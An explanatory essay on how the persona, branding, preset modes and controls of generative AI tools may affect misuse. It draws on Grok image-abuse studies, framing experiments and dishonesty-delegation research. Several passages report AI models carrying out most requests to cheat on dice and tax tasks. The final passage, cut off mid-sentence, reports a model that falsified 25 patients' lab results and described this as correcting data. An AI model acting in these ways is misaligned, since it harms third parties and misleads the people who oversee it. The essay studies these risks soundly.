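# How the persona and framing of generative tools shape rates of misuse

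## How could the look and character of a tool change how often it is misused?

Generative AI tools are programs that produce new text, images, sound or video on request. ChatGPT can draft a complaint to a landlord, for example, and an image editor can remove a stranger from a holiday photo. Companies also choose the manner of their tools, so one chatbot may be dry and professional while another is joking and provocative. Critics suspect that a joking, provocative manner leads people to do more harm with a tool. The most familiar case is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, but the question applies to any generative tool.

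Misuse means using a tool to harm or wrong someone, or to break the law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fraud, extortion, defamation, child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) among the criminal uses. NCII means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. A man who uploads a colleague's holiday photo and asks for a nude version is misusing the tool, but asking for a dirty limerick about nobody in particular isn't misuse. Nudification apps advertise undressing people in photographs as their whole purpose.

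A user gives a generative tool a prompt, which is an instruction, and often an input, which is the material the instruction acts on. In an example from *Survey of User Interface Design and Interaction Techniques in Generative AI Applications* (Luera, Rossi and colleagues, 2024), the input is an audio file and the prompt is a request to cut it to one minute. The distinction matters because the prompt "make the dress shorter" is harmless with a shop's catalog photo but may be abusive with a photo of a neighbor.

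A tool's persona is the character it conveys through its name, voice, tone and manner. A few lines of text can create one. The randomized study *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) used short instructions to make ChatGPT's voice mode either "delightful, spirited, and captivating" or "formal, composed, and efficient". Framing is how a company presents the tool through its brand, advertising, button labels and visual style. A company could sell the same face-swapping program as an aid for film editors or as a way to prank your friends.

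A preset mode is a ready-made setting that steers the output without a detailed instruction, like the "Vintage" filter in a photo app or a button marked "Fun" or "Spicy". A default is what the tool does when the user changes nothing, such as saving a finished picture to a private folder. Friction is anything that requires time, effort, money or exposure before a person can do what they want, such as having to open an account. Designers sometimes add friction on purpose. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built one chatbot that rejected prompts under 20 words and another that showed its answer only while the user held down four keys. All six of their designs took their 24 participants more work and more time than an ordinary chatbot. They wanted to keep writers involved in their own writing and did not study abuse, but a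 tool that makes each exchange slower or harder could also deter an impatient person from misusing it.

Safeguards are the training, filters and rules that stop a tool from producing harmful output. They are separate from persona and framing, but much of the subject's difficulty comes from how often the two change together.

### Four numbers multiplied

The number of harmful outputs that reach other people is a product:

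shared harmful outputs = requests × attempt rate × compliance rate × sharing rate

The attempt rate is the share of requests that ask for something harmful. The compliance rate is the share of those requests that the tool carries out, and the sharing rate is the share of the resulting outputs that reach other people. Suppose a plain tool and a mischievous one each receive a million requests. Every number in this table is invented.

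| | Plain tool | Mischievous tool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Attempt rate | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| Harmful requests | 20,000 | 40,000 | 2 |
| Compliance rate | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| Harmful outputs | 4,000 | 24,000 | 6 |
| Sharing rate | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Shared harmful outputs | 400 | 12,000 | 30 |

The thirtyfold gap is the product of three factors: a factor of 2 from what users ask for, 3 from what the tool agrees to do, and 5 from what happens to the output afterwards. In this example, mischievous branding has at most doubled how often people ask for harmful things, though someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that it had made people thirty times worse.

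The doubling can still matter. Doubling the attempt rate adds 400 shared harmful outputs with the plain tool's safeguards and sharing rate, but 6,000 with the mischievous tool's. Because the terms multiply, a small influence on users' behavior matters most where safeguards are weak and sharing is easy.

A tool's persona can change how many requests people make, and there is good evidence for this. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, randomly assigned 9,586 new users of the platform Agnes AI to a warm, engaging persona or a concise, neutral one, with the same underlying model. Over 18 days, the warm persona raised the number of chat rounds by 24.2% and the number of files produced by 12.3%. The researchers did not count harmful requests. If these had stayed a constant share of chat rounds, they would have risen by about a quarter without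 anyone's intentions getting worse.

A tool's name, advertising and preset modes probably affect the attempt rate, since they can give users the idea of misuse or suggest that nobody will mind. The compliance rate depends largely on safeguards, though a persona may affect it too, because the model instructed to be edgy is also the one that must refuse harmful requests. A vague preset makes the two rates hard to separate. If a user uploads a photo, presses "Spicy" and receives a nude, it is hard to say whether the user attempted misuse or the tool supplied it. Anyone who applies the formula needs a stated rule for such cases.

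Defaults and friction most directly affect sharing. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps that making and sharing sexual images of a real person used to take: find a capable tool, obtain and upload a photo, generate the image in private, then distribute it somewhere else. When a chatbot answers inside a public thread, every generated image is shared by design, without the user having to decide to publish it.

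The terms also affect one another, which the formula doesn't show. People may give up after repeated refusals, or return and bring others if they get what they asked for. So even a real difference in attempt rates between two tools could result from their safeguards.

### The same people, or different people?

A selection effect is a difference that arises because a tool attracts different people, not because it changes how they behave. It could produce the whole doubling in the table. In another invented example, some users make harmful requests one time in five on any tool, everyone else never does, and all users are equally active. If the first group is 10% of the plain tool's users, the attempt rate is 2%. If a mischievous brand attracts more of them, so that they make up 20% of its users, the rate doubles to 4% even though nobody behaves differently.

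Misuse seems concentrated enough that a few people joining a tool could change its misuse rate. Fontana and colleagues traced 1,526 cases of sexualized images on Grok to 839 users, nine of whom accounted for 20.3% of the cases. If those nine had used another tool, the abusive share of Grok's image conversations would have fallen from 3.05% to about 2.4%.

There is also some evidence that people who want this material move between services. In the spring of 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing NCII, and within about a week MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for it, shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked three other sites through these events and found that activity around such images rose on all of them. On one site the rise began before the law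 passed, so the closure can't account for all of it. Still, the result is consistent with people keeping the same intentions when they switch sites.

A selection effect still raises total harm when a brand draws people already inclined to misuse to a tool with weak safeguards. If they leave a tool that carries out 20% of their requests for one that carries out 60%, they do three times the damage with the same intentions. The remedy would differ, though, because changing the logo would do little if the same people could find the same weak safeguards under another name.

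The other obstacle is confounding, which arises when a second cause accompanies the one under study and their effects can't be separated. Mischievous branding often comes with weak safeguards, sometimes in the same announcement. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) advertised a chatbot whose persona had a "rebellious streak" and, a few lines later, promised that it would comply with requests other systems refuse, answering "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". If such a product is then misused more than a sober competitor, the comparison can't show whether the persona or the weak safeguards were responsible.

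Playful tools often have loose safeguards, but not always. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes in generated images, found that Google's playfully named Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's soberly named GPT Image 2. Some of the prompts that Nano Banana 2 turned down were neutral ones about Persian or Brahmin people, so its behavior reflects strictness rather than good judgment. Still, researchers would need playful tools with strict safeguards to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the filter.

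### Which total?

A misuse rate is the number of harmful uses divided by a stated total, so it depends on which total is chosen. Fontana and colleagues collected about 2.04 million public conversations with Grok in February and March 2026. In 50,041 of them, Grok had produced an image that the researchers could still retrieve, and 1,526 of those were confirmed cases of a user asking for sexualized imagery of a person and getting it. The rate is 3.05% per image conversation, about 0.07% per conversation of any kind, and 4.2% per user who requested an image. All three are correct, so a company and its critics could cite very different rates from the same study.

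These figures exclude refused requests, because the researchers looked for abuse only where Grok had generated a picture. The 3.05% therefore depends on both how often people tried and how often Grok complied. A low figure could mean that few people tried or that many tried and were refused.

How a study defines harmful use matters as much as the total it reports. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images from Grok. That category is far wider than NCII because it includes anyone in a swimsuit, with or without their consent. The organization also published its figures in early January, before the period Fontana and colleagues observed. For both reasons, comparing 53% with 3% does not show a steep fall in abuse.

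The choice of total is especially likely to mislead when comparing personas, because a persona can change how much people use a tool. Suppose a charming chatbot leads its users to make 24% more requests, and all the extra requests are innocent. The attempt rate falls from 2% of requests to about 1.6%, which makes the chatbot look safer, but the rate per user, the number of harmful requests and the number of people harmed stay the same.

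### How much each kind of evidence can bear

Randomized experiments are the best evidence on whether a tool's presentation causes misuse, because they assign users to versions by chance, which removes the selection effect. Li and colleagues checked this by classifying each user's opening message, sent before the persona had replied, and found no detectable difference between the two groups in what people had come for. An experiment that randomly assigned branding, kept the safeguards fixed and counted harmful requests would isolate the first factor of two in the table. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a real generative tool.

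Before-and-after comparisons rank next, and their weakness is that other things can change at the same time. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro partly addressed this by building a synthetic control, a weighted blend of the other pornography sections on the same sites, to estimate what would have happened without the law and the shutdown. They could not separate the effects of the law and the shutdown, which came within days of each other. The same problem arises when a company renames a product and rewrites its filters in the same week.

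Audits measure the compliance rate well, but they can't measure the attempt rate because the researchers send the prompts themselves. For Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images*, reporters ran a batch of 43 prompts and got sexualized images for 29. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined identical or near-identical requests. *AnimalFarm* (2026), an audit of hateful pictures of humanlike characters, splits compliance into how often the models return an image and how often that image is hateful. The models returned an image for 92.1% of 14,250 queries, and 95.9% of those images were hateful, so 88.3% of queries produced a hateful image. The result depends heavily on the prompts. GPT Image 2 almost always returned a picture in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, but it returned none for a third of the text-only prompts in *AnimalFarm*.

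Raw counts of incidents or reports are the weakest evidence, and the most quoted. In 2025 the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material received more than 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Amazon sent 1.1 million of them, with no actionable information. Just over 7,000 of the 1.5 million involved users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the reporting form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", which Amazon ticked for suspected matches to known images in its training data. In July 2025 *The New York Times* published the figure for the first half of the year, which was 485,000 reports, 380,000 of them from Amazon. For about six months afterwards, news reports and the press release for a Senate bill mistook that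 figure for a wave of newly generated material.

Even an accurate count of incidents has to be compared with how much a tool is used. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm in the United States drew a chatbot response that encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The number of these responses grew by a factor of about 1.7 from 2024 to 2025, but the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled, so the share that drew such a response fell by almost half. Those users were mostly looking for help. The rate of attempted deliberate misuse is harder to estimate, because the people responsible don't identify themselves and their failed attempts go unreported, so there is no reliable count of attempts to compare with total use.

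## Does a mischievous name or design change what people do?

Attempts at misuse are easier to count in an experiment, because researchers can give everyone the same questions or choices and vary only the presentation. The experiment closest to mischievous branding predates generative AI. *Strangers on a Plane* (John, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2011) found that students admitted to more illicit and embarrassing behavior when a survey had a cartoon devil on it.

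### The devil survey

The researchers set up laptops at Carnegie Mellon University and offered passing students a candy bar for taking a short web survey. Every student read that researchers at the university were running it, and every student answered the same 15 yes-or-no questions, mostly about sex, drugs and dishonesty. Each student saw one of three designs, chosen at random. The devil site had the title "How BAD Are U???" in red letters. The official site had the university's crest and a long title about an "Executive Council Survey on Ethical Behaviors". The plain site had only the words "Survey of Student Behaviors" in black on white.

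On average, the 200 students answered yes to 28% of the questions on the devil site, 21% on the plain site and 17% on the official one. The gap between the plain and official sites was small enough to be chance, so the devil design seems to have loosened people up, and the crest probably did little to make them guarded. Some of the questions describe wrongs against another person:

| Have you ever... | Devil | Plain | Official |
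|---|---|---|---|
| tried to peek at someone's e-mail without their knowing? | 45.1% | 26.6% | 29.2% |
| driven when probably over the alcohol limit? | 29.6% | 17.2% | 16.9% |
| encouraged someone to drink while trying to seduce them? | 22.5% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| secretly watched someone undress? | 19.7% | 12.1% | 4.7% |
| made up a serious excuse, such as a death in the family? | 35.2% | 39.1% | 26.2% |

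Results for individual questions are uncertain because each group had only about 65 to 70 students. For example, the fourfold difference for secretly watching someone undress comes from about 14 people on the devil site and 3 on the official one.

John and colleagues also report that students on the devil site were on average 1.98 times more likely to admit to the behaviors than students on the official site. That figure is the average of 15 ratios, one for each question, so a rare behavior like trying cocaine counts as much as a common one like looking at pornography. The average admission rate was about two-thirds higher on the devil site.

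The team repeated the comparison twice, and the effect shrank each time:

| | People compared | Devil site | Official site | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 136 | 28% | 17% | 1.98 |
| Experiment 3, intrusive questions | 160 | 33% | 26% | 1.52 |
| Experiment 4, no privacy reminder | about 325 | 33% | 29% | 1.17 |

The effect of 4 percentage points in experiment 4 is probably a better guide than the 11 points in experiment 2, because small first experiments often overestimate an effect. Both experiments used the same 15 questions, so a change of questions can't explain the drop. The devil may also have had less effect on the participants in experiment 4, who were older and had all just finished another task, and some of whom were recruited on a city street.

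### Permission, or less worry about privacy?

In the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Hinting That It's Good to Be Bad* (2010), Loewenstein explained the result by saying that the devil "sort of winks at you", which gives people the idea that bad behavior is fine. If he was right, the study bears directly on tools with a mischievous persona. In the academic paper, the explanation is instead that the unprofessional design stopped people from worrying about their privacy.

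Most of the evidence supports the paper's explanation. After the survey, students who had seen the devil reported less concern about who might read their answers, averaging 1.8 on a five-point scale against 2.3 for each of the other groups. In experiment 3, the design changed admissions on intrusive questions, such as whether someone had failed to repay a loan, but not on tame ones, such as whether they had ever eaten until they felt sick. Students in that experiment also rated how "cool" each behavior was. Seeing the devil did not change those ratings, which should have risen if it had made vice look attractive.

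In experiment 4, half of the participants first sorted phishing e-mails, fraudulent messages that try to extract passwords and similar information, from ordinary spam. The other half sorted endangered fish from fish that weren't endangered. The devil raised admissions among people who had sorted fish but made no difference among those who had sorted e-mails. This would be expected if the devil worked by keeping privacy out of people's minds, though the difference in its effect between the two groups was only just statistically significant.

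In Experiment 1, visitors to the *New York Times* website rated the ethics of various behaviors. Some also answered a direct question about whether they had done each one. Others disclosed this indirectly by choosing between two rating scales, one for people who had done it and one for people who hadn't. When asked directly, 12.9% admitted cheating on a tax return, compared with 21.7% in the group that chose a scale. Across the intrusive questions, the average ratio of indirect to direct admissions was 1.48, so a change that wasn't mischievous had about as large an effect as the devil did.

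Still, "cool" is a crude measure of permission. Somebody can think that spying on a person undressing is uncool and still feel, on a page with a cartoon devil, that nobody there will hold it against them. That sense of a tolerant audience, which the researchers didn't measure, is much of what critics fear from a joking chatbot. Students on the devil site did consider the questions less intrusive, but the difference was tiny, 2.1 against 2.2 on a four-point scale. So the privacy explanation has better support, but the experiments don't rule out Loewenstein's.

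The results also don't separate the effect of mischief from that of amateurishness. The devil site differed from the others in its title, lettering, color and logo, and the researchers made it look unprofessional by using features that earlier work had linked to disreputable sites. When 30 other students looked at screenshots, they rated it far less secure than the official site. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette implied that the survey takers themselves had made this judgment, but the study doesn't show that. No version was only mischievous or only amateurish. A commercial AI tool with a cheeky persona is usually polished, so it may have only one of the two qualities that led people to confide in the devil site.

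The biggest limitation is that the study measured what students admitted, not what they did. Because the researchers assigned the designs at random, the groups should have peeked at about as many inboxes before the survey, so the devil design changed only what students reported. The researchers also had no way to check whether the answers were true, though students who had seen the devil reported less temptation to deny things they had done and no more temptation to claim things they hadn't.

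### Renaming a game

Experiments that rename a game measure what people do, though the acts are minor. Most use a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people decide separately whether to cooperate. Engel and Rand (2014), in *What does "clean" really mean?*, paid each player 20 cents if both cooperated and 8 cents if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 28 cents. Each player therefore earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both refuse than if both cooperate. Refusing is a mild way of wronging someone for profit, so the game is only loosely comparable to misuse.

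In the classic experiment, *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), pairs played seven rounds of the same game, which was called the "Community Game" for some and the "Wall Street Game" for others. Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher under the community name, though this estimate is based on 48 players. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2023) lists 11 experiments of this kind, and this difference is by far the largest among them. People who tried to predict the players' choices expected the name to matter much less than it did. The players' reputations did not predict who cooperated, but the name did, which counts against explaining everything by selection effects.

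Later results are smaller and much less consistent. Ellingsen and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, found a difference of 18.5 points with 448 players. Columbus, Münich and Gerpott (2020), in *Playing a different game*, ran two studies with 1,615 participants in total. The name mattered when players had to choose between cooperating and refusing, but not when they could choose how much to cooperate. In three of the 11 experiments listed by Bernold and colleagues, cooperation was slightly lower under a community name. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) used a repeated game in which one player moves first and found significantly higher contributions under the Wall Street name.

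The reversals may occur because a name means different things to different people. Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2014), in *Social framing and cooperation*, mention an experiment in which German participants contributed less under a community name than under no name. Its researchers suspected that the word "community" had unpleasant associations for them. The same could easily happen with software, where one user might see a button marked "Spicy" as a dare and another might find it embarrassing.

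Bernold and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 188 people in Zurich. Players in groups of four each received 20 points and could put any number of them into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. In a single round, the name made no detectable difference. People gave 11.2 points on average under the community name, 11.5 under the Wall Street name and 10.5 with no special name. Over ten rounds with changing partners, the averages moved further apart, to 11.2, 7.4 and 8.3 in the same order. This suggests that a single-round test can miss an effect that builds with use. The evidence is weaker than the number of participants would suggest, though, because players in the same session kept meeting and reacting to one another, and there were only two sessions for each name.

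Branding is best compared with a neutral presentation, since a company can always choose a plain name. Engel and Rand made that comparison with 809 decisions. Telling players that they were competitors setting prices in a market roughly halved the odds that they would cooperate, while telling them that they were on a team made no difference. They concluded that people who get no story imagine a cooperative one. The devil survey had a similar result, since the devil changed people's answers and the crest hardly did. The Zurich experiment had the opposite result, so bad labels do not always have more effect than good ones. Over ten rounds, the community name raised contributions above the neutral level, and the Wall Street name did not significantly lower them.

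### What does the name change?

Researchers disagree about why a name sometimes changes behavior. It might change what people want, by making them feel greedier or more generous, or it might change what they expect of others. Many people will cooperate if they think the other player will, and the name "Wall Street" suggests that the other player won't.

Ellingsen and colleagues separated these explanations by having some pairs move one after the other, so the second player didn't have to guess what the first would do. If the name changed what people wanted, it should still have affected their choices, but the effect disappeared. Dreber and colleagues (2013), in *Do people care about social context?*, removed the guessing altogether with a dictator game, in which one person divides some money and the other has no say. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's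 dilemma but not in the dictator game*, summarize that study as finding no significant effect of the name on generosity.

Goerg and colleagues then ran both games with people from the same pool, without varying the name. Some participants chose how much of their own money to give the other person, and others chose how much of the other person's money to take, with the same final payments possible either way. In the prisoner's dilemma, people were more than twice as cooperative when giving as when taking, and they expected the same of their partners. In the dictator game there was no significant difference. With 96 dictators, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, but any effect would have to be much smaller than the one in the prisoner's dilemma.

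There is a decent case that names work through expectations. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* adds to it, because the difference between the two names vanished once the researchers accounted for players' beliefs about one another. But Columbus and colleagues measured both beliefs and preferences and found that neither explained the effect, while how far players saw their interests as conflicting with the other person's did. These findings may disagree less than they seem to. Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, describe a common view that a name brings to mind a familiar kind of situation, along with its norms and how others are expected to behave in it. On that view, "How BAD Are U???" might have reminded students of a party quiz, where confessing is the point of the game.

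This dispute matters here because misuse usually resembles the dictator game, in which only one player makes a choice. The person using an AI tool to undress the colleague in the holiday photo doesn't need to guess what she will do. If names work only by changing what people expect of a partner, a mischievous name should have little effect on an act like this.

An important exception, also described by Goerg and colleagues, is a dictator game by Capraro and Vanzo (2019) in which one person chose who would get 50 cents. People were more generous when the researchers described the choice in terms of stealing or taking than in terms of giving or donating. Those words express a moral judgment about the act itself, which "Wall Street" doesn't. This suggests that the wording of a button in an AI tool may matter more than the tool's brand. A cheerful word for undressing someone may encourage misuse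 mainly because it replaces a word that would have made people stop. That is an inference from choices about 50 cents and would need to be tested with real buttons.

### From surveys and games to AI tools

None of these experiments involved an AI tool. They make it plausible that presentation can change an attempt rate, but they don't show by how much. The made-up example in the earlier table assumed that a tool's mischievous branding doubled the attempt rate. With the devil, admissions nearly doubled only in the smallest of the three experiments, and only when measured by the average of ratios. In the largest, the ratio was 1.17. Nobody knows whether presentation would affect requests more or less strongly than it affects admissions. The stakes also differ, since losing a few cents to a stranger is far less serious than finding a fake nude of yourself online.

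The devil survey may resemble generative AI use more closely than it seems to, because a prompt also discloses something about the person who writes it. Someone who asks a tool for a nude picture of a colleague is telling a company what they want to do, and fear of exposure may be part of what stops people from asking. A jokey design that reduces this fear could raise the rate of attempts without making anyone think the act is acceptable. If so, the result from experiment 4 suggests that a timely reminder about privacy could cancel the effect.

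Feeling unobserved may also lead people to ask for the same thing more bluntly, which makes misuse harder to measure. The same user might ask a formal tool for "a lighter outfit" and tell a mischievous one to take the woman's clothes off. A researcher who counted only explicit requests would find a higher attempt rate on the mischievous tool even if both sets of users wanted the same picture. An experiment on branding would have to count veiled requests as well, or give participants a fixed task and see what they produce. Experiments in which people delegate a task to a machine come closer to this, because they record what people tell the machine to do.

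The Zurich experiment suggests that a name may not affect everyone equally. Before the games began, Bernold and colleagues measured how much each player cared about other people's earnings. Over ten rounds, the considerate players' contributions fell from 76% to 67% of their points under the community name, and from 49% to 29% under the Wall Street name. The self-interested players gave less and less under every name. If AI tools work the same way, branding would mostly affect people who would otherwise behave decently and have little effect on the few heavy users who produce a large share of the abuse. A mischievous name could then add many occasional offenders but change the total number of harmful images much less.

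## Do vague controls and preset modes make people ask for worse?

The devil survey measured what people would admit, and the renamed games measured how they treated another player. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured what people told a machine to do for them, which is closer to using an AI tool. Everyone faced the same temptation, but about a quarter of those given one kind of control cheated, compared with about 85% of those given another.

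### The dice and the dial

Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one US cent for every dot they reported, whether or not the report was true. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35. Reporting ten sixes would have paid 60 cents, so lying could earn a participant at most 25 cents extra. The sums are trivial, but earlier research found that behavior in this task predicts fare-dodging on public transport and deceptive sales practices.

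In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three instructed a simple program to report for them.

| Group | What participants did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported themselves | Entered the result of each roll | about 95% |
| Wrote rules | Told the program what to report for each face of the die | about 75% |
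| Chose training data | Picked example reports that were accurate, sometimes too high, or always six | about 50% |
| Turned a dial | Picked one of seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Random assignment rules out a selection effect in that study. In the second study, with 801 people, participants in the machine groups could report the rolls themselves instead of delegating. About half delegated in every group, although the researchers had expected the dial and the training data to attract more people than the rules. Those who delegated were honest at nearly the same rates as people who had been given no choice. So people don't seem to have sought out a vague control, but they cheated more when they had one.

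In a supplementary experiment, people chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and they picked fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans. A tool known for bending rules might attract users in the same way.

The 15% honesty figure for the dial is close to the 14% that random choice would produce, because only the lowest of the seven settings counted as honest. Someone who moved the dial up one notch for a few extra cents counted as a cheat. But people weren't choosing at random. Between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose the highest setting, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research. Random choice among the six dishonest settings would have put only a sixth there. The main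 results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of the share of honest people. The dial clearly increased cheating, but "85% cheated" makes the change sound more drastic than it was.

### Getting the lie without asking for it

Köbis and colleagues explain the result by what they call the moral cost of cheating. Most people dislike seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest, and this holds them back even when they would gain from lying. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial toward profit can tell themselves that the machine worked out how to get there. This plausible deniability can ease the user's own conscience as well as persuade onlookers. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview with two of the researchers, Rahwan compares it to telling someone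 to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way, instead of telling them exactly how to lie on the form.

Some participants in later experiments, who wrote instructions in their own words, hinted that they wanted the machine to cheat. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes one who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Others asked directly, including one who wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income."

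Separate evidence suggests that people use uncertainty about a machine to ease their consciences. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments with 5,639 participants, who chose between paying for a mosquito net for one child and vitamin supplements for seven. They could also delegate the choice, and more did so when the delegate was an AI than when it was another participant. People rated an AI's moral abilities more highly when they had the option of delegating to it, especially if real donations depended on the decision. They had no money to gain, so the likely attraction was relief from responsibility. This supports part of the theory, but choosing between two good causes is very different from asking for something harmful.

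Other results fit the theory less well. People who write rules for a machine can't plausibly deny what they asked for, yet about 25% of them cheated, compared with 5% of those who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected. Delegating to a machine may make lying easier even for someone who has to spell out the lie, though some of the 25% could have made a mistake in one of their six rules. The team also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions and found no clear pattern. The moral discomfort of cheating is therefore mostly inferred from behavior, and nobody has observed it falling as the controls get vaguer.

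### What if the dial says "cheating"?

Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* that the four groups differed in too many ways to show why the dial had such a large effect. Writing six rules, for example, is a different task from moving a slider. Their study therefore gave all 788 participants the same seven-point dial and varied two other things. Half saw a table showing what the program would report at each setting. Separately, half saw the labels "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

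The table did not make people more honest, as it should have if people cheat because they don't quite know what the machine will do. The average setting was 4.28 with the table and 4.09 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants who had the table did use it. They tried out about 7.5 settings on average before deciding, compared with 2.8 for the others, and predicted the program's reports more accurately.

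The labels had a substantial effect:

| | "Accuracy" to "profit" | "Honesty" to "cheating" |
|---|---|---|
| Average setting | 4.80 | 3.56 |
| Chose the honest setting | 11% | 30% |
| Chose the most dishonest setting | 31% | 20% |
| Average bonus | 51p | 46p |

An honest report earned 35p, so the moral labels reduced the average dishonest gain from 16p to 11p, or by about a third.

I would read this as a correction to the theory, one that separates not knowing from not saying.

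Participants who had the table knew exactly what they were asking for but cheated as much as everyone else. Having to choose a setting with the word "cheating" on it put some people off. That fits the earlier experiment in which people grew more generous when the researchers described a choice as stealing. It may also explain why Köbis and colleagues got the same results when they relabeled their own dial to run from "not prioritize profit at all" to "fully prioritize profit", since both versions mentioned profit but not lying.

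The labels at both ends of the dial changed together, so it is somewhat unclear which word affected people's choices. The appeal of "honesty" may have mattered as much as the aversion to "cheating." Participants may also have guessed from the word "cheating" what the researchers were studying. Even with these labels, one person in five chose the maximum.

Uncertainty about the chance of getting caught may matter more than other kinds of uncertainty. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people cheated by larger amounts when a machine checked their reports under ambiguous rules than when a human was involved.

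### Typing the request instead

Most AI tools have a text box, so Köbis and colleagues also tested ordinary language. In their third study, 390 people wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a machine. Going by what the writers later said they intended, about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating. That matches the rate in the group that wrote rules and is far below the rate in the group that used the dial. They found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

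This fits the theory poorly, because a text box lets people be as vague as they like, and the researchers had listed ordinary language among the controls that might make cheating easier to request. One possible reason is that writing a hint takes some effort, whereas a dial makes every request vague automatically. Writers may also have hinted more than they admitted. Outside readers thought that 40% of the instructions asked for cheating, mainly because they saw many more requests for partial cheating than the writers did.

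For a tool designer, the text box is the right comparison for the dial, since users type when there is no preset. The dial's 85% is a little over three times the text box's 25%. Counting only full cheating avoids the problem of the seven settings. By that measure, the dial's rate is roughly 28% to 44%, or two to three times the text box's rate of about 15%. These ratios are rough because they compare separate experiments. People in the text study had also watched videos of honest and dishonest instructions before they wrote their own.

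### Whether the machine goes along

The program behind the dial followed every setting, but a commercial AI model can refuse. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, who could earn a bonus by doing what the writer wanted. GPT-4 carried out 93% of the requests for full cheating in the dice task, and the people carried out 42%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In another test, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%.

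The team then tried three warning messages. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, another called inaccurate reporting a form of dishonesty, and the last prohibited misreporting the die. The team tested each message both in the system prompt, where a company puts its standing instructions, and at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating in all six cases. The other three models mostly kept cheating in five of them and stopped only when the prohibition came at the end of the user's request.

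Rahwan calls that remedy impractical, partly because someone who wants to cheat won't add a sentence forbidding it. But a company could add the sentence automatically, as the researchers did. The harder problem is that the sentence has to name the specific act, so the company must foresee it. That might be manageable for a photo editor, where undressing people is an obvious risk, but hopeless for a general assistant.

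The fourth study used a tax task instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross, so under-reporting took money from a charity. In the working-paper version, Köbis and colleagues report that 22% of the 1,390 instructions called for some cheating. People intended to declare 82.9% of their income through a machine and 85.0% through a human, a small but statistically significant difference.

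Machines carried out 61% of the requests for full evasion, compared with 26% for humans. Both declared the full income in 35% of these cases. In the rest, they compromised by hiding only part of it, which humans did 39% of the time and machines 4%.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the compliance test on current ones. Newer studies address the related question of whether a model will break rules when a user gives it only a goal. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 workplace tasks, each in two versions. One version demanded a result, and the other only made clear that the result would be welcome. In one task, a model had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 rewrote the lab results of 25 others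 and described this as correcting data.

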